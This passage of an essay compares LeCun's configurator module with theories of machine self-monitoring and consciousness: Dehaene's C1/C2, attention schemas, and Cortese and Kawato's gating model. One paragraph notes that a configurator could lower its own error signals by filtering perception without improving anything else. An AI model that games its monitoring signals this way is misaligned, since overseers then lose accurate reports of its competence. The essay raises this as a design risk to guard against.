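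If Sackur and Dehaene's result survives the objection about weak evidence, it suggests a more useful approach, which is to test whether the robot can combine two operations it has never practised together, as the participants had to. Passing a result from one process to another would not be enough, because LeCun's world model already passes its predictions to the cost module along a connection that the designer built. An observer could ask the robot to count the washers by sight and then turn the screw that many times. If no engineer had connected counting to turning and the robot had never trained on the combination, it would need some way to make the count available to a process that wasn't already set up to receive it.

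## Does the configurator monitor the agent, as LeCun suggested?

LeCun's configurator could receive plenty of information about the agent. He suggests that it may need to judge whether the agent's perceptions and predictions are right, but he describes no way for it to do so. He declines to speculate about machine consciousness but mentions two types of consciousness that Dehaene and his collaborators call C1 and C2. He relates C1 largely to the modulation of attention. C2 requires the ability to monitor oneself, which he calls "perhaps assimilable to what the configurator module needs to do".

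This remark is cautious, and "needs to do" states a requirement without a mechanism. In his acknowledgments, LeCun names Dehaene among the people whose conversations with him shaped the paper, so LeCun probably knew the theory from more than one article.

### C1 and C2

The two terms come from the article LeCun cites. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) argue that the word "consciousness" covers two kinds of computation. C1 is global availability, which means that the whole system can recall a piece of information, act on it and report it. C2 is self-monitoring, in which a system obtains information about its own processing, such as how sure it is or whether it has just made a mistake. The paper labels processing that involves neither as C0.

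Their example is a car with a low-fuel light. In today's cars, the light comes on and nothing else changes, so the car drives past petrol stations that are on its map. With C1, the car's other modules would receive the information and work on the problem together. With C2, the car would also have a record of its abilities. It would "know" that its map can locate petrol stations. It would also keep a list of its subprograms with an estimate of how likely each is to succeed, and lower an estimate when a part failed.

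LeCun links C1 to the modulation of attention, which is only half right. Dehaene and colleagues agree that William James's definition of attention, as the mind taking possession of one object out of several, is close to C1. But for them, only the last stage of attention admits an item to the workspace. Modulating attention changes what gets through the earlier, unconscious stages, whereas C1 concerns what the rest of the system can do with an item once it enters, which LeCun leaves out. If C1 were only the modulation of attention, the configurator would fit C1 better than C2, since LeCun lists focusing attention among its effects.

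An agent could have C2 without a workspace, since Dehaene and colleagues describe the two as largely independent. Typists slow down after mistakes they don't consciously notice, which is C2 without C1. False memories show the reverse, because a person can have a memory in mind without accurately judging how far to trust it. The two may also be separable in language models. Dehaene and Naccache report that Claude's J-space, its workspace-like set of representations, exists before the training that turns the model into an assistant, but self-monitoring seems to appear only with that training. For example, after Claude fails to follow an instruction to suppress something, words such as "damn" appear in its J-space.

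### Why inputs from every module aren't enough

There are good reasons to think a controller like the configurator would need C2. Dehaene and Naccache argue that a system can't route information flexibly unless it maintains a model of its own capacity, and routing signals is part of the configurator's job. Some evidence from the brain also supports this. Dehaene and colleagues cite studies in which inactivating parts of the prefrontal cortex, the region LeCun compares to the configurator, impaired judgements about performance but not the performance itself. The same result also shows that a system can do a task without judging how well it does it.

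The configurator's inputs don't settle whether it monitors the agent. A low-fuel light carries information about the car, yet Dehaene and colleagues class it as C0. The cost module's energy is a similar kind of reading. Suppose the robot's world model predicts that a plan will end with the nut on the screw, and the cost module gives that state an energy of 0.2. The energy would be the same whether the model had learned from thousands of such nuts or none. Energy measures how good a predicted state would be, so the configurator would need a separate signal of how reliable the prediction is.

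LeCun's world model can represent uncertainty by predicting several possible futures, which might count as a form of self-monitoring. Dehaene and colleagues include programs that compute with probability distributions among the few existing machines with some self-monitoring. But the world model can only spread its probability over futures it has learned to expect. If someone has magnetised the bench, a dropped nut will stick where it lands, while the model divides its probability between rolling left and rolling right. LeCun also makes the agent's intrinsic motivation, rather than the configurator, respond to uncertain predictions.

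C2 also includes reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one perceives from what one imagines or remembers. Researchers have linked hallucinations in schizophrenia to a failure of this ability. LeCun's agent would need it because its cost module scores present and predicted states in the same way. Suppose the agent predicts that a plan will end with the nut on the screw, and the cost module gives that predicted state an energy of 0.1. If the configurator received this number with no indication that the state was only predicted, it might move on to the next subgoal before the arm had moved.

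A label on each state would prevent that mistake. Labelling the contents of the current state is harder, because the world model fills in what the sensors miss, such as the thread inside the nut. That thread could be stripped, so the configurator needs a label marking this part of the current state as a guess.

### A planner that notices its own bad predictions

An engineer could give the configurator a measure of reliability by training five versions of the world model's final layers, each on a different sample of the data. Their predictions should agree where the data are plentiful, but will usually differ where the data are too scarce to constrain them.

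Suppose the robot is about to turn two nuts, one of plain steel and one with a nylon lining that it has never handled. Each version predicts how far each nut will turn.

| Nut | Five predictions, in degrees | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 88, 89, 90, 91, 92 | 90 | 1.4 |
| Nylon-lined | 20, 60, 90, 130, 150 | 90 | 47 |

If the cost module scores only the average prediction, both plans get the same energy, and the robot treats the two nuts alike. A configurator that also received the standard deviation could respond when it exceeded 10. For the nylon-lined nut, it could limit planning to one small turn at a time, raise the weight on excessive force and prime perception to follow the nut's angle closely. As the world model learned from these turns, the five versions would converge, and the configurator could restore its usual settings.

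This configurator would represent something about the agent's own processing and use it to change that processing, which is a modest form of C2. It could still miss an error if all five versions made the same one, such as predicting that a nut will roll on the magnetised bench. The robot would therefore also have to compare its predictions with what happens. The short-term memory already stores predicted states, which are much of the information needed for that comparison.

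Human error detection may rely on a similar disagreement. People often realise their mistakes immediately after responding, before any feedback. Dehaene and colleagues give two explanations. The brain may continue to gather evidence after the response, or two circuits may process the same data and signal an error when their results differ. They think the second better explains how quickly people detect errors.

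Dehaene and colleagues also describe artificial systems with parts of this ability. One approach trains a second network to predict how well the first will perform. Another system, PathNet, learns which path through its many specialised networks suits a given task, and tracks which internal configurations have succeeded to guide later processing. PathNet is close to a self-monitoring configurator, although a record of past success doesn't measure uncertainty about a particular prediction. The controller that Hamrick and colleagues built in 2017 changes how a planner works, but Dupoux and colleagues describe it as switching from simulation to a quick reaction according to the difficulty of the task.

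A monitoring signal is also useless if the configurator can improve it without improving anything else. The configurator can do this with energy because it sets the weights on the cost. Prediction error is a better signal, since it depends on what happens in the world, but the configurator could lower this too by priming perception to leave out everything that moves unpredictably. The agent would need an occasional check against sensor data that the configurator hasn't filtered.

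Experiments on infants suggest how to test such an agent. Dehaene and colleagues describe a study in which toddlers could point to the box where they thought a toy was hidden or ask a parent for help, and they asked specifically when they were likely to be wrong. A robot could have a button that calls a person. If it pressed the button for every rusty nut, it might only have learned that rusty nuts are difficult. A better test would use two robots with different training, one of which had practised with nylon-lined nuts. If each robot called for help with the nuts that it handled badly itself, it would be monitoring its own competence.

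The experimenter could test whether the configurator was responsible by cutting off its reliability signal. If the robot went on fastening familiar nuts as before but no longer called for help at the right times, the result would resemble the effect of inactivating the prefrontal cortex.

### Does System M come closer?

As described, System M, the controller for learning that LeCun later proposed with Dupoux and Malik, fits C2 better than the configurator does. Its inputs include what Dupoux and colleagues call epistemic signals, such as confidence, prediction error, novelty and the rate of learning, which come from monitoring the agent's own components. System M is also supposed to act on these signals. Dupoux and colleagues compare this to children who start exploring or ask for help when they recognise that their own understanding is insufficient. The 2022 paper is less specific about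 the configurator's inputs.

System M's monitoring of prediction error seems to qualify as C2, even though one could call it just a more elaborate low-fuel light. Its core rules are a fixed table, so a jump in prediction error would automatically switch the agent to learning. But the unconscious slowing of a typist may be just as automatic, and Dehaene and colleagues accept it as C2. It seems to qualify because the signal concerns whether an operation went wrong. Prediction error meets this standard, unlike a battery reading, though Dehaene and colleagues make the distinction less clear by including fuel consumption in the image the car would have of itself.

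A fixed table would also lack something they want in a self-monitoring machine. The car they describe continually updates its estimates of how well each subprogram handles different tasks. System M would need a memory for such estimates, or the learning systems would have to supply them.

Its signals would also have to be accurate. If the robot reports 90% confidence but succeeds only 60% of the time, System M will keep it working when it should be learning. System M is supposed to organise the learning of the other systems, but it needs well-calibrated signals from them, and their signals may be poor before they have learned anything. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and propose evolving good starting points over many simulated lives.

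Even accurate signals would go only to System M. Dehaene and colleagues argue that C2 is more useful when combined with C1, because a system can then hold its confidence in mind, reason about it and report it to others. They cite evidence that two people make better decisions together than either does alone when they share how confident they are. A robot with only System M might switch to cautious exploration without being able to tell a colleague that it was unsure about the nut.

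### The overseer and the "illusion" of consciousness

LeCun speculates that the "illusion" of consciousness in people may be a side effect of a configurator-like module that "oversees" the rest of the brain, which would be a stronger kind of supervision. He calls this idea highly speculative and his whole comparison with brains "somewhat speculative".

A user on the forum of the company Numenta reposted a fuller version, attributed to LeCun but without a link to the original, in the thread *Yann LeCun on GI and much ballyhooed "consciousness"*. In this version, the world model simulates wind and water when we sail a boat, and pieces of wood when we build a table. An overseeing configurator sets our goals and prepares the model for each activity, and this "might be what gives us the illusion of consciousness". The statement also calls consciousness an effect of the brain's limitations, since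 a brain with room for many world models wouldn't need it.

In the paper, a larger brain wouldn't need a configurator, and the illusion of consciousness would disappear too. The forum statement differs slightly in saying that a larger brain wouldn't need consciousness itself, and so treats consciousness as the configurator's work rather than its side effect.

Neither version explains why overseeing should produce an illusion. A configurator could oversee other modules just by assigning them tasks, and that wouldn't give the system a false idea of itself. If it also kept a simplified description of what each module was doing, that description could be wrong. LeCun's speculation needs a configurator that represents the processes it controls, but he doesn't say that the configurator in the brain would do so.

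### Controlling attention by modelling it

Attention schema theory could supply the missing step. In 2015, Michael Graziano and Taylor Webb proposed that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, the attention schema, much as a person needs some sense of where her arm is to move it well. The schema leaves out the neural details, and according to the theory, people who say they have an inner awareness are reporting its contents. Dehaene and Naccache take seriously the related possibility that our consciousness is a "user illusion", a fallible inner model of ourselves.

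*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* treats the theory as an account of how a system adapts its attention to the problem at hand, which sounds very much like the configurator. But LeCun's configurator could adapt attention without having a model of it. For example, it might send perception a token for "nut" without detecting that the blinking lamp had still taken most of the attention.

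With an attention schema, the configurator could predict the effect of its own settings. If a is the share of attention each object receives and g is the configurator's current setting, the schema A would compute

predicted a[t+1] = A(a[t], g[t])

This has the same form as the world model's rule, with attention in place of the state of the world and settings in place of actions. Suppose the schema predicts that the token will put 80% of attention on the nut, but the nut receives only 30%. The configurator could strengthen the token, or it could plan its settings much as the actor plans movements, by trying several on the schema before using one.

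An experimenter could test whether such a model helps by training two neural networks to keep their attention on a moving target among distractors, and giving only one of them a running estimate of where its attention is. A better score for that network would be weak evidence, because any extra input might help, so she would also have to corrupt the estimate. If the network then lost the target in the direction of the error, it must have been using the estimate for control. This result would still not show whether the network had any awareness, or would claim to have it.

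An attention schema would satisfy only part of C2. With it, the configurator could detect that the robot was attending to the nut, but not whether the robot was right to think the nut was tight.

### A gate that monitors the models

Mitsuo Kawato and Aurelio Cortese made monitoring and gating a single process in a model they first proposed in 2021. *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness* (Cortese and Kawato, 2024) describes a brain made of many modules, each with a pair of models. One model infers an abstract state from detailed signals, such as a nut from a pattern of edges. The other generates the signals that a nut should produce. The mismatch between the two models is the module's prediction error.

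A gating network in the prefrontal cortex turns these errors into "responsibility signals", which are high for modules that currently predict well. If we leave out prior expectations, which also play a part, and write e for a module's error, the responsibility of module i is

λ_i = exp(−e_i) / sum of exp(−e_j) over all modules

Cortese and Kawato identify these signals with metacognition and link consciousness to the signals' entropy, which measures how evenly responsibility is spread across modules. When entropy is low, one module or a few dominate, and the agent is conscious of what those modules represent. The table shows three cases with three modules.

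| Prediction errors | Responsibilities | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 |
| 11, 13, 14 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.76 |

The last row shows a weakness of this simple form. All three modules predict badly, but the responsibilities are the same as in the first row because they depend only on the differences between the errors. The gate would therefore give as much weight to the least bad model as to a good one. A constant in the denominator, like the γ in LeCun's memory formula, would correct this by keeping all the responsibilities low when no module fits.

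Cortese and Kawato say that, contrary to global workspace theory, consciousness doesn't need a global broadcast. On their view, it is enough for the prefrontal cortex to select a module and communicate with it in both directions. A gating signal can therefore matter for consciousness even if no content reaches every module, which suggests that a configurator that sends only settings could too. But their gates have to depend on how well each model is currently predicting, whereas LeCun's configurator sets up the modules for a task. Their gating network also contains an abstract copy of the selected module's content, so it does more than open and close gates.

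The theory makes some testable predictions. Because each module has its own responsibility signal, people should be able to judge their confidence about several features of an object, such as its colour and motion, as quickly and accurately as about one. Conscious content should be unitary, though, as it is in binocular rivalry. But Cortese and Kawato acknowledge that nobody knows where the brain's modules begin and end, and that the paired models mostly can't be measured directly.

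Their proposal also casts doubt on LeCun's claim that a brain with many separate world models might not need a configurator. A robot with separate fixed models for nuts, jars and doors would never have to reconfigure them, but it would still have to work out which model fitted the situation and which should control its only arm. LeCun expects the illusion of consciousness to disappear in such a brain, whereas Cortese and Kawato propose that selecting among many models makes a brain conscious.
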